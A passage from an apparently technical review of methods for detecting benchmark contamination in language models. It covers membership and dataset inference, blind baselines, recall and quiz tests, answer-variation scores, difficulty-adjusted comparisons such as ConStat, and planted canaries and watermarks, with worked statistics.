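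Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert suggest that the training and test splits differ in difficulty, style or construction, and that the test detected this difference. This is plausible, but they did not check it directly on OLMo 2. Their label for MMLU is also uncertain. About 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining text comes from DCLM-baseline, a web collection in which an earlier search found close copies of 27.7% of MMLU items. OLMo 2 was therefore probably trained on some MMLU items, though perhaps not on those in the split that the test flagged.

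Post-hoc dataset inference seems to have done best on OLMo 2, with 13 correct results out of 15, only one more than labeling every case "not exposed" would have given. It indicated exposure only once, for GSM8K in the largest model, and the GSM8K test split was too small for the method to run. CoDeC's score for the GSM8K training split fell from 86% in the smallest model to 17% in the largest, although all three models had trained on it.

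The Polish models give the clearest example of false alarms. One of the datasets tested was an alignment dataset, which developers use late in training to teach a model which answers people prefer. Dataset inference flagged its training split in all 11 models, but the published totals imply that only three had trained on it. Five of the other eight were base models, which had not yet gone through fine-tuning or alignment. CoDeC made a similar error on another dataset, giving one of these base models scores of 95% and 96% on two splits of fine-tuning data that the model had not seen.

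Dataset inference also missed most of the real exposure in the specialized models. It detected only one of 12 cases in which a Polish model had trained on one of two fine-tuning datasets, for which the researchers had only about 1,600 and 1,150 examples per split. Among the seven medical models, dataset inference detected the training split of MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, in four models, but it didn't detect the MedQA training split, from a similar benchmark, in any.

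### Differences in date and style

Research on tests for single texts provides stronger evidence that differences between texts can be mistaken for exposure. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" classifiers, which never query the model. On each of eight datasets used to evaluate membership inference, a blind classifier beat the best published result. Three of the gaps were under one percentage point, but others were very large.

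In WikiMIA, the seen texts describe events before 2017 and the unseen texts describe events from 2023 on. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best published test identified 43.2% of the seen texts, while a classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%. Even a rule that only checked whether a text mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%.

Seen and unseen texts can still differ when their dates match. Another dataset contained books from the online library Project Gutenberg, and its creators chose seen and unseen books first published in the same period. But the library added the unseen books to its site later, after its standard preface had changed. For example, some web links in the preface ended in ".htm" in older files and ".html" in newer ones. Using such details, Das and colleagues identified 55.1% of the seen books at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 18.8% for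 the best membership test.

When a blind classifier does well on a dataset, that dataset can't show whether a membership test responds to exposure or to the text, though the test may still detect something real. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how much the choice of unseen texts matters. They first compared Wikipedia articles from the Pile's training split with articles from its test split. On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, a test that subtracts a second model's loss had an AUROC of 0.579. When they replaced the unseen articles with ones written from August 2023 onward, the AUROC rose to 0.796. The model and the seen articles stayed the same, so the new unseen articles must have caused the increase.

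Removing unseen texts that overlap heavily with the training data can create the same problem, because ordinary texts share many phrases. Duan and colleagues removed unseen texts that shared more than 20% of their 7-grams with the training data. On GitHub code, this raised the AUROC of the zlib ratio from 0.690 to 0.908. The filter had kept only unusual code, which is harder for any model to predict. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found in *SoK* that a blind classifier could separate this filtered code from the seen code with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.51 for a random split.

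Differences between the texts can also hide exposure. *OLMo-Detect* compares results on matched and deliberately mismatched texts. On web pages about mathematics, the same mismatch raised the AUROC of perplexity by 0.29 and lowered the AUROC of the zlib ratio by 0.31. An auditor therefore can't assume that a poor comparison set makes a negative result more trustworthy.

Date-based datasets are still common. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges that its updated version of WikiMIA probably has the same weakness as the original. Niu and colleagues used both WikiMIA and a newer version in 2026.

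### Results on properly matched texts

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches seen and unseen texts without holding any back before training. Developers shuffle the training data, so the texts used just before and just after any point in training come from the same distribution. A copy of the model saved at that point was trained on the earlier texts but not the later ones. For Pythia, the researchers used a copy saved after 97,000 training steps and took the unseen texts from the next 1,500 steps.

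Blind classifiers had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.51 on these texts, as expected for a fair comparison. Wang and colleagues ran six membership tests, including the loss, the zlib ratio and Min-K%, on five Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUROCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above chance. On OLMo 7B the best result was 0.521, with a standard error of 0.013.

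If the true AUROC were 0.521, the efficacy would be about 0.07. By the earlier planning formula, an audit of 1,000 items would then have less than 80% power even if the model had seen every item. However, these results are for English web text that the models had seen about once. Benchmark items may appear many times or late in training, and both make detection easier.

Meeus and colleagues measured how repetition affects detection in CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose training data contains randomly generated sequences inserted for an earlier study. The best test for heavily repeated sequences compares the model's loss with a second model's. Its AUROC was 0.54 for sequences inserted 10 times and 0.70 for those inserted 1,000 times. *OLMo-Detect*, which also covers later stages of training, reports an average AUROC of 0.68 for the best test on matched texts.

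The near-chance results in *CheckMIABench* are compatible with the success of dataset inference on the Pile. With 1,000 texts in each group, a p-value of 0.01 requires an AUROC of only about 0.53. An AUROC this close to chance is hard to establish for a single score, and dataset inference also combines several scores.

### Invalid comparisons and low power

Most of the errors in the audit come from invalid comparisons or low statistical power. In an invalid comparison, the suspect and unseen texts differ for reasons other than exposure, and the auditor mistakes this difference for contamination. When power is low, the comparison may be fair, but the signal is too weak or the sample too small, so the auditor misses the exposure and concludes that the benchmark is clean.

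Dataset inference made 39 errors in the audit, 14 of them false alarms and 25 misses. All the false alarms came from the OLMo 2 and Polish training splits. The misses came from the Pile, the medical models and the Polish fine-tuning data. A single accuracy figure combines the two kinds of error, although they have different remedies.

More data increases a test's power, but if the comparison is invalid, it also makes a false positive more likely. Suppose the model has seen neither of two sets, but they differ slightly in style, so a membership score separates them with an AUROC of 0.54. With 100 texts in each set, t is about 1 and the p-value is about 0.16. With 1,000 texts in each, t is about 3.2 and the p-value is below 0.001, which would look to an auditor like strong evidence that the model had seen one of the sets.

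This also limits what a blind classifier can show. A result near 0.5 is reassuring for a test on single texts, but a dataset-level test can add up differences that the classifier barely detects, as in the earlier experiment with blog posts. Meeus and colleagues warn that their simple classifier gives only a lower bound on the difference between two sets, since a better classifier might find more.

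To check for an invalid comparison, auditors can run the same test on models that can't have seen the benchmark. The Polish base models served this purpose, and a positive result for them showed that the alignment data differed from its comparison set. To check for low power, auditors can run the test on data the model is known to have seen, with the same number of items and a similar degree of exposure.

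### When the tests are still useful

The audit also found that when a matched unseen set was available, dataset inference gave no false alarms and detected most of the exposure, even with benchmark-sized samples. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend the method only when such a set exists. Most existing benchmarks have none, and the published test split is a risky substitute unless the items were assigned to splits at random.

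Comparing many models on the same texts can help when no matched set exists. Any difference between the suspect and comparison texts is then the same for every model, so a model with an unusual result is worth investigating. In a final task, separate from the 335 results, the researchers compared three families of open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Gemma 3 was the only family for which dataset inference did not flag the GSM8K training split, and its CoDeC scores were consistently lower. The researchers infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on that split.

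Nobody outside the companies can check this inference, and models can react differently to the same texts for reasons other than exposure, as the three OLMo 2 models did with CoDeC. An outlier is therefore a good reason to ask the developer about the training data, but by itself it is weak evidence that one model was trained on a benchmark and another was not.

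## What can be found from the model's outputs alone?

Most outside auditors of commercial models see only text, so they can't run probability-based tests. They can look for traces of the benchmark in what the model writes, or for an unexplained advantage in its scores. Traces can prove exposure, but they don't show whether the score changed. Auditors can estimate that change by comparing scores, though the comparison can't prove that exposure caused it.

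| Strategy | What the auditor does | What a clear positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Asks the model to complete or recognize an item | Exposure, if a model that never saw the item could not have guessed the text |
| Repeated sampling | Compares many answers to the same item | Unusually uniform or varied answers, which exposure may explain |
| Performance comparison | Compares scores on the original items and on other items | An advantage on the original items that their difficulty doesn't explain |
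| Planted markers | Looks for a random pattern hidden in the benchmark files | Exposure to the files, with a known false-positive rate |

### Completing an item

The simplest recall test gives the model the first part of an item and asks for the rest. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) compares a prompt that names the dataset and split with one that doesn't. One example uses an item from WNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, about a dog that chases a cat up a tree. When the prompt named the dataset, GPT-4 produced the published second sentence exactly, "The cat waited at the top." Without the name, it wrote a longer sentence of its own.

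Golchin and Surdeanu tested ten random items from each split. Under their better rule, a split counts as contaminated if another copy of GPT-4 finds at least one exact match or two near-exact matches. Its results matched human experts' judgments in 92% to 100% of cases, but the experts were also judging the completions, so this doesn't confirm whether the splits were in the training data. As a more direct check, Golchin and Surdeanu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on three datasets, and the method then found an exact copy from each.

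Golchin and Surdeanu's other rule checks whether the output overlaps more with the original when the prompt names the dataset. Contamination is not the only possible explanation for such an increase, though they argue that it is. The name also tells the model what style to imitate, which it could have learned from the training split or from papers about the dataset. A match is also weaker evidence when the text is short, since a six-word sentence is much easier to guess than the exact details of a code fix, which OpenAI's probes recovered for some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

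A model's failure to reproduce benchmark items is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on them. If a model can reproduce 5% of the items it was trained on, testing ten of them at random will miss the contamination about 60% of the time. Some commercial models also have filters that stop them from repeating copyrighted text.

### Restoring a missing part

Deng and colleagues proposed a test called Testset Slot Guessing, which hides part of a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. In one version, the auditor hides a wrong answer option and tells the model which option is correct. Knowing the subject helps a model much less with guessing the exact words of a wrong answer than with finding the right one. In the other, the auditor removes one word from the question.

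Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran both versions on 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject.

| Model | Hidden option, exact | Hidden option, at least half the tokens | Missing word, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6% | 37.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.0% | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9% | 43.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 37.0% | 54.3% |
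| Qwen3-235B | 21.4% | 42.7% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |

Reddy M and Karmakar flagged a question if the model restored the missing word or at least half of the hidden option. On average this flagged 72.5% of the questions, and they conclude that the models had memorized the vast majority of the questions. The evidence doesn't show that the models memorized that many. They compare the missing-word results with a chance rate of about 0.002%, which assumes that the model picks a word at random from its vocabulary. The rest of the sentence often makes the missing word obvious, so a model that never saw the question would do far better than 0.002%.

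The results for DeepSeek-R1 also seem to come from a technical problem. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute them to "distributed memorization", but R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the scoring program compared both the reasoning and the answer with the hidden option, exact matches would be rare and partial matches common. R1 also answered only 29% of a separate set of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 53% to 83% for the other models.

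Exact matches on wrong options are better evidence, but they also need clean controls. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied the hidden-option test to newly generated questions. Three models guessed the hidden option much less often than on older benchmarks, but still guessed some correctly. The researchers suspect that the visible options sometimes form a pattern. For instance, if the visible options are 10, 20 and 40, a model may guess 30 without having seen the question.

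### Recognizing the original wording

A model may recognize a text that it can't reproduce. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) gives the model the original item and three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms. The model must choose the original or answer "none of these". Its reply is a single letter, so filters that block copyrighted text rarely interfere.

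Models tend to favor certain positions in a list, whatever the options say. Golchin and Surdeanu measure this bias with a first quiz that contains only altered versions. They then put the original in each position that the model chose less often than chance, and keep the best result. If p is the share of originals that the model finds, and q is the share of first-quiz questions on which it chose the same position, the estimate corrected for chance is

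(p − q) / (1 − q)

Suppose a model chooses option B for 12 of 100 questions in the first quiz, and for 61 of 100 when option B is the original. The corrected estimate is (0.61 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.12), or about 56%. Golchin and Surdeanu would report contamination of 56% to 61%.

This correction removes the model's bias towards certain answer positions but not a preference for natural wording. The original is usually the only option that GPT-4 didn't edit, and Zhao and colleagues found that a classifier could recognize GPT-4's paraphrases almost perfectly. A model might therefore pick the original without having been trained on it. An auditor could check this by giving the same quiz on unpublished items. The exposed fraction could also be higher than the upper figure, because a model may fail to recognize items it was trained on.

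### Unusually uniform answers

Instead of comparing the model's text with the benchmark, an auditor can ask the same question many times and compare the answers with each other. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, assume that a model that has memorized an answer will keep repeating it. Their method is called CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution):

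1. Generate one answer with the randomness turned off, so that the model always picks the most likely token.
2. Generate many more answers with some randomness. Fifty is the usual number.
3. Count how many tokens must change to turn each random answer into the first one.
4. Calculate the share of random answers that need changes to at most 5% of the maximum answer length. This is at most 5 tokens if the auditor cuts answers off at 100.

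The method flags the item if the share is above 1%. With 50 samples, a single close match is therefore enough.

Dong and colleagues calculate that if each token has an average probability of 0.95, the chance of repeating the same 100 tokens is only about 0.5%. But if the model is more confident, with an average probability of 0.99, the chance is about 37%. A capable model could therefore repeat itself on a question that is easy for it without having memorized anything.

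In tests on fine-tuned models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, CDD had an AUROC of 0.76 for code and 0.85 for mathematics. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, found much weaker results on models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The table shows the share of GSM8K items that each method classified correctly for the largest of these models, where 0.50 is chance. Training made three passes over the data, so the model saw each copy of an item three times.

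| Fine-tuned weights | Copies in the data | CDD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapter | 10 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Large adapter | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Large adapter | 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| All weights | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All weights | 5 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| All weights | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

CDD worked only when training had made the model produce almost the same answer every time, so varied answers don't show that a model is uncontaminated. Sela chose the cutoff that worked best for CDD on the test items, so a poor cutoff doesn't explain the failures. Larger models memorize more easily, which may explain why Dong and colleagues got better results.

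Dong and colleagues also use the samples to correct the score. They discard duplicates and any answer within two token changes of the first answer, then score the rest. This can remove memorized answers, but it also removes correct answers that the model gives consistently because it can solve the problem.

### Unusually varied answers

In *DVD*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead look for high variation in the answers of models trained on rewritten versions of test items. They suggest that such a model sometimes follows a memorized solution and sometimes works the problem out, so its answers should vary more than those of a model that always takes the same approach.

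Their method also generates 50 answers. For each one, it adds up the log-probabilities of the 20 least likely tokens and divides by the length of the answer. The DVD score is the variance of these 50 values. If the model follows memory in a share w of its answers, and the two kinds of answer have different averages, the difference adds

w × (1 − w) × (difference between the averages)²

to the variance. If the averages differ by 0.4, this adds 0.04 when half the answers come from memory, but only about 0.008 when 95% do. By this formula, the signal disappears when the model always follows memory, which is where CDD works best.

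DVD detected rewritten leaks of mathematics problems and graduate-level questions with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.77 in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, while CDD scored 0.49 to 0.60. Liang and colleagues report that DVD beat every other method throughout, but Min-K%++ did slightly better in one case, with 0.681 against 0.667. DVD needs the probabilities of the generated tokens, which makes it a gray-box method. It also requires separate calibration for each kind of task, because answers to open-ended questions vary more even without contamination.

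### Comparing scores on old and new items

Performance comparisons more directly address whether contamination has distorted a model's score. The best-known early example is GSM1k, a set of new grade-school problems that Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. According to the summary in *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), accuracy fell by up to 8% for some model families and hardly at all for others.

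The difficulty is that a score can fall simply because the new items are harder:

score on original items − score on new items = effect of exposure + difference in difficulty

Dekoninck and colleagues point out that small differences between GSM8K and GSM1k might explain part of the fall in scores, and that the GSM1k study had no statistical test. Even careful rewording can change a question's difficulty. Opoku and Banahene cite Xiao and Cheng's reanalysis of *ConStat* data, in which clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original HellaSwag items than on paraphrases. An auditor who assumed the two versions were equally difficult would mistake this gap for a very large contamination effect.

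The change in difficulty can also differ between models. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o paraphrase 100 MMLU questions. Four of the six models tested did worse on the paraphrases, by 6 to 14 points, but GPT-4o itself did 9 points better. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that a model probably finds questions easier when it generated them, which may partly explain GPT-4o's gain.

Another approach compares items from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. *BenchChecker* (2026) audits two bug-fixing benchmarks, using code repositories from after each model's cutoff as a clean control to calibrate its test. The test indicated that every closed-source model examined had trained on the repositories behind both benchmarks. These models also did significantly worse on the tasks that remained after suspected leaks were removed.

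The first result is unsurprising, since the repositories are popular and most of the fixes date from before 2023. Training on a repository also doesn't prove training on a particular fix. The drop in score has the same weakness as estimated performance gain, because the remaining tasks may be harder. The cutoffs are uncertain too. When a developer hadn't published one, the researchers assumed it was three months before the model's release. Angulo and colleagues note that outsiders can't verify published cutoffs either, and that later rounds of training blur them. If some of the "later" repositories were in the training data, the controls would look too familiar and the test would lose power.

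An older model can help separate the effects of exposure and difficulty. Suppose a model scores 70% on problems from before its cutoff and 58% on later ones. Another model, trained before any of the problems appeared, scores 50% and 41% on the same two sets. The later problems therefore seem harder, and difficulty could account for 9 of the 12 points if it lowers both models' scores by the same amount.

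### Adjusting for difficulty with ConStat

*ConStat* makes this adjustment with about 20 reference models, plus an imaginary model that guesses at random. It ranks the reference models' scores separately on the original benchmark and on a reference benchmark, then pairs the scores by rank. The following scores are invented.

| Rank among reference models | Reference benchmark | Original benchmark |
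|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 37% |
| 4 | 50% | 28% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% |

A suspect model that scores 60% on the reference benchmark should therefore score about 37% on the original. Its actual score minus this prediction is δ, the estimated effect. *ConStat* draws a smooth curve through the pairs to handle scores that fall between them. It also repeats the calculation on random resamples of both the models and the items, which gives a p-value and a margin of error.

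To test the method, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned models on half of a benchmark or on rephrased versions of its items. With newly generated questions as the reference, *ConStat* detected 60 of 61 contaminated models. Its estimates explained 94% of the variation (R²) in the models' actual advantage on the half they had trained on. The one model it missed had gained only about 5 points.

Dekoninck and colleagues then tested well-known models from 2023 and 2024. They estimated an effect of about 8 points both for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, where it scored 39%, and for Llama 3 70B on ARC-Challenge. These effects are relative to the reference models, so if exposure had raised every reference model's score by 5 points, δ would not include those 5 points.

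The adjustment also assumes that a change in difficulty affects the suspect model much as it affects the reference models. This assumption can fail. For example, when the reference for GSM8K was MathQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, δ for Microsoft's small Phi-2 model was 39 points. Dekoninck and colleagues doubt that this is ordinary contamination. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, which Phi-2 was trained to do, while their MathQA test allowed only a single-token answer.

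A high δ also doesn't prove that the model was trained on the test items. Three top-ranked 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard each had an estimated δ of about 7 points on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection could explain this, because the leaderboard had thousands of entries and developers often chose settings by their benchmark scores. *ConStat* counts such inflation as contamination, but it can occur without exposure as defined here.

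### Measuring the difference in difficulty

When no suitable reference models exist, an auditor can measure the effect of rewriting on items that no model has seen. Opoku and Banahene write two new versions of each benchmark item, keeping its numbers, facts and answer. They do the same for a private set of control items, where any difference between the versions must come from the rewriting or chance. They then subtract the control difference from the benchmark difference and add an allowance, because rewriting may not affect the two sets equally.

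Suppose the model's advantage on the original benchmark items is between 2 and 10 points, and its advantage on the first versions of the control items is between −3 and 3 points. With an allowance of 2 points, the effect of exposure is between

2 − 3 − 2 = −3 points and 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 points

The result is therefore inconclusive, although the uncorrected advantage was clearly above zero.

Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on 200 items each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, and found no advantage that pointed to exposure. The upper end of the range for the advantage was about 5 points or less in four of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, and never exceeded 21 points. But their rule for reporting contamination had low power, detecting a simulated 10-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits.

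### What a comparison with rewritten items misses

Exposure to the original items can also help a model answer the rewritten ones, and comparing the two scores then understates the distortion. To measure this, Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four models on the original wording of 100 GSM8K items, with four training runs for each model. Relative to items that had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing the two versions would therefore show only 6 of the 25 points and miss about 76% of the effect (95% interval: 50% to 113%).

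In these models, a leak that raised the score by 25 points would look smaller than the 10-point advantage that the audit usually missed. The proportion may differ for leaks in pretraining, but *ConStat* reported a similar problem in its GSM8K experiments. Among the models it detected with both kinds of reference, δ was on average 2.28 times as large with newly generated problems as with paraphrases. New problems are therefore a better reference for estimating distortion, although their difficulty is harder to match.

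### Can an updated benchmark replace the original?

Some researchers rewrite a benchmark to get a cleaner score instead of to detect a leak. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of doing this on ten models and five benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on the original benchmark and measured two properties of each update:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the update.
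- Resistance is the share of updated questions on which the model gets the same result before and after it trains on the original benchmark.

Comparing results question by question matters because the overall score can stay the same while the model gets different questions right. The table shows averages for MMLU. Mild contamination means training once on the benchmark mixed with 20,000 other examples, and intensive contamination means training three times on the benchmark alone.

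| Update to MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Six kinds of rewording combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions about related facts | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

None of the 20 strategies combined high fidelity with high resistance. None of the 16 that aim to keep the meaning had significantly higher resistance than the original on all five benchmarks. The four that change the meaning resisted contamination better on the two benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tested them, but they altered what the questions measured. Heavy rewriting can also make the answer key wrong. For example, one strategy changed a general question about the voting age to ask about the United States, where the correct answer is different.

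Both measures are somewhat strict. Resistance falls whenever fine-tuning changes an answer, even if the model didn't use its memory of the leaked item. Fidelity falls when a small change in wording switches a borderline answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The results are therefore better for comparing updated benchmarks with the unchanged one than for estimating how much distortion remains.

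### Markers planted before release

Benchmark authors can make later audits much stronger by hiding a random pattern in the files before they publish them. The simplest marker is a canary string, a long random code. If the code has 32 hexadecimal digits and the auditor gives the model the first 16, a model that never saw the code has a chance of about 1 in 18 billion billion of guessing the rest. Failing to complete the code is only weak evidence that the model never saw the benchmark, because the developer may have trained on copies of the questions without the code, or the model may not have memorized it.

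A watermark spreads the pattern over the questions themselves. The benchmark's creators could find 100 places where two synonyms fit equally well, and flip a coin for each to decide which one to publish. A model that wasn't trained on the benchmark will match each coin flip with a probability of exactly one half, whatever words it prefers. If a model prefers the published word in 65 of the 100 places, the p-value is about 0.002.

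In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one that wrote the survey) apply the same principle to answers. They add an unusual phrase to some of the questions and replace the correct answer with one drawn at random. A model that trains on these questions may learn to give that answer whenever it sees the phrase. The auditor later checks whether the model's most common answer to questions with the phrase is the planted one.

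With ten answer options, a clean model matches the planted answer with a probability of exactly 1/10. This is true even if the model always chooses A when it is unsure, because the authors drew the planted answer at random and the clean model has no information about the draw. With B phrases, each with its own independent draw, and K possible answers, the probability that a clean model matches at least t of them is

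Σ C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B − i), for i from t to B

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. For eight phrases and ten options, this gives the following false-positive rates.

| Matches needed to report contamination | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 57% |
| 2 of 8 | 19% |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5% |
| 7 of 8 | 0.00007% |

The auditor needs no clean controls, because the rate comes from the authors' random draws and not from assumptions about the model.

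Cheng and colleagues modified a tenth of the questions in part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fine-tuned five models with one pass through the result. Four of the models matched all eight planted answers and the fifth matched seven, while the clean models matched at most one. The method also worked on open-ended tasks, where the planted answers began with particular phrases, although Llama 2 7B matched only four of eight.

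The formula guarantees a low false-positive rate but not high power. Detection was less reliable on small benchmarks, which contain fewer examples of each phrase. A developer could also remove the phrases or weaken what the model learned from them, and a paraphrased leak might not include them. A positive result also doesn't show how much contamination changed the score. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for one pass on the original questions, without any planted phrases, its accuracy on those questions rose from 16.1% to 47.5%. They could measure this rise only because they had tested the model beforehand.

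These markers cannot reveal past exposure to a benchmark that its authors released without one. If someone added a marker to GSM8K today, the older copies would remain on the web, and checking for the marker would not detect that a model had trained only on those copies.

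## How do effect and detectability differ between kinds of task?

About ten copies of a test item can greatly raise a model's score on one kind of task and barely change it on another. In pretraining experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a 350-million-parameter model's accuracy rose by 25 points on multiple-choice questions that appeared twelve times in its training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put ten copies of a set of competition mathematics problems into the training data of a 344-million-parameter model, and its accuracy stayed close to that of an uncontaminated model. Both teams used about 20 training tokens per parameter. The benchmarks differ in several ways, but the most important difference is probably how much a model has to remember to answer correctly.

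### Multiple choice

Many multiple-choice evaluations count an answer as correct if the model gives the right option a higher probability than each wrong one. The options are often only a few tokens long. Suppose a model gives the right option a log-probability of −2.1 and the most probable wrong option −2.0. If exposure raises the right option's log-probability by 0.2, to −1.9, the answer changes from wrong to right, although the model still gives that option a probability of only 15%.

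Such a small change is very hard to detect. If the whole item has 40 tokens and nothing else changes, its average log-probability rises by only 0.005. If this average has a standard deviation of 0.5 across unseen items, the efficacy is 0.01. By the planning formula, an audit would need about 62,000 items, even if the model had seen all of them.

Exposure usually leaves a stronger trace because the model also trains on the question's wording. The trace and the gain in score can therefore come from different parts of the item. In Shihab and colleagues' small-model experiment, for example, leaked answers alone left no trace in the token probabilities.

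Short questions also give the auditor fewer tokens to measure. Pooling many items compensates for this on a large benchmark, but not on one with 198 questions. PaCoST avoids part of the problem by measuring the model's confidence in its answers instead of the probability of the question. An auditor who sees only the model's text output can use the hidden-option test if questions the model has not seen are available for comparison.

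### Open-ended mathematics

MATH problems have no answer options, so a model that relies on memory has to reproduce a worked solution. To have a 50% chance of reproducing 200 tokens, it must assign each token a probability of about 0.997 on average.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies. The test set has 5,000 problems and about 1.4 million tokens. A program checked whether each final answer was mathematically equivalent to the reference answer.

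Accuracy stayed near the clean level with ten copies or fewer, but jumped to near the maximum at around 100. That is a very large amount, about 2% of the largest model's training data and about a fifth of the smallest model's. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the jump may happen with fewer copies in models of commercial size.

Exposure affected the token probabilities much earlier than the accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss on the reference solutions:

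loss ≈ floor + c / (training compute)^s

The floor is the loss that, according to the fitted curve, would remain with unlimited computing power. It was 3.59 for clean training data and 0.03 for data with 316 copies. A single copy was enough to bring the loss of almost all the models below the clean floor, but it hardly changed their accuracy.

An outside auditor may still find it hard to detect one copy. Schaeffer and colleagues used matched clean models and averaged the loss over 5,000 problems. One copy also made up at least 0.02% of the training data, and the floor is extrapolated from small models. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their result may conflict with the weak membership signals that Hayes and colleagues found.

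#### Rewording, temperature and length

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the models on two altered versions of MATH. One reworded the problems but kept the numbers, while the other kept the wording but changed the numbers, and therefore the answers. In the reported results, which go up to 316 copies, accuracy was never above 0.04% (two out of 5,000) on the reworded problems and was zero on the problems with new numbers.

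The models had therefore memorized exact text. However, the clean models could solve almost no MATH problems, so the contaminated ones lacked the mathematical ability to adapt a leaked solution. A more capable model might keep part of its gain.

Memorized solutions were also sensitive to temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks the next token. At 0 the model always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it samples from its own probabilities. Scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with ten copies or fewer, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

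Accuracy fell more on long solutions because the model can diverge from the memorized text at every token. For the largest model with 316 copies, the same rise in temperature cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. A model that continues correctly with a probability of 0.994 at each token would show a similar pattern, completing 100 tokens 55% of the time and 400 tokens 9% of the time.

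The real probabilities are not constant, because a model becomes surer of a memorized text as it gets further into it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token t usually follows

loss at token t ≈ F + A / t^k

where F is the loss that remains late in the solution, A sets the size of the early loss and k sets how fast it falls. The probability of reproducing a solution of T tokens is then approximately

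P(T) ≈ exp(−F(T − 1) − A(T^(1−k) − 1) / (1 − k))

The following table uses invented values to illustrate the three patterns that they describe.

| How the loss behaves | Values | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never falls to zero | F = 0.02, A = 0 | 14% | 0.03% |
| It falls slowly to zero | F = 0, A = 0.1, k = 0.5 | 17% | 2% |
| It falls quickly to zero | F = 0, A = 0.5, k = 2 | 61% | 61% |

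In the last row, a model that gets through the beginning can continue almost indefinitely. More copies make a model behave more like this, while a higher temperature has the opposite effect. The decline with length is better established than its exact shape. For heavily contaminated models, the paper describes it as exponential in one place and as closer to a power law in another.

An auditor with black-box access could compare a model's scores at low and high temperatures to check for contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum", but they had no model that could actually solve the problems, so it is unknown how much a capable, uncontaminated model's score would drop. Even their nearly uncontaminated models, whose scores were already low, lost half their scores at high temperature.

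Fine-tuning after contamination also complicates the comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned the models on MATH's practice problems, the loss on the test solutions fell for models trained on fewer than ten copies of them and rose for those trained on more. The loss on problems with new numbers fell in 14 of 17 cases, so the contaminated models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the test. A worse test result after fine-tuning can therefore mean that the model is forgetting leaked solutions.

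Scoring errors can be as large as the effect of contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used evaluation program accepted only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions, and they helped its developers fix the problem.

### Coding and agent tasks

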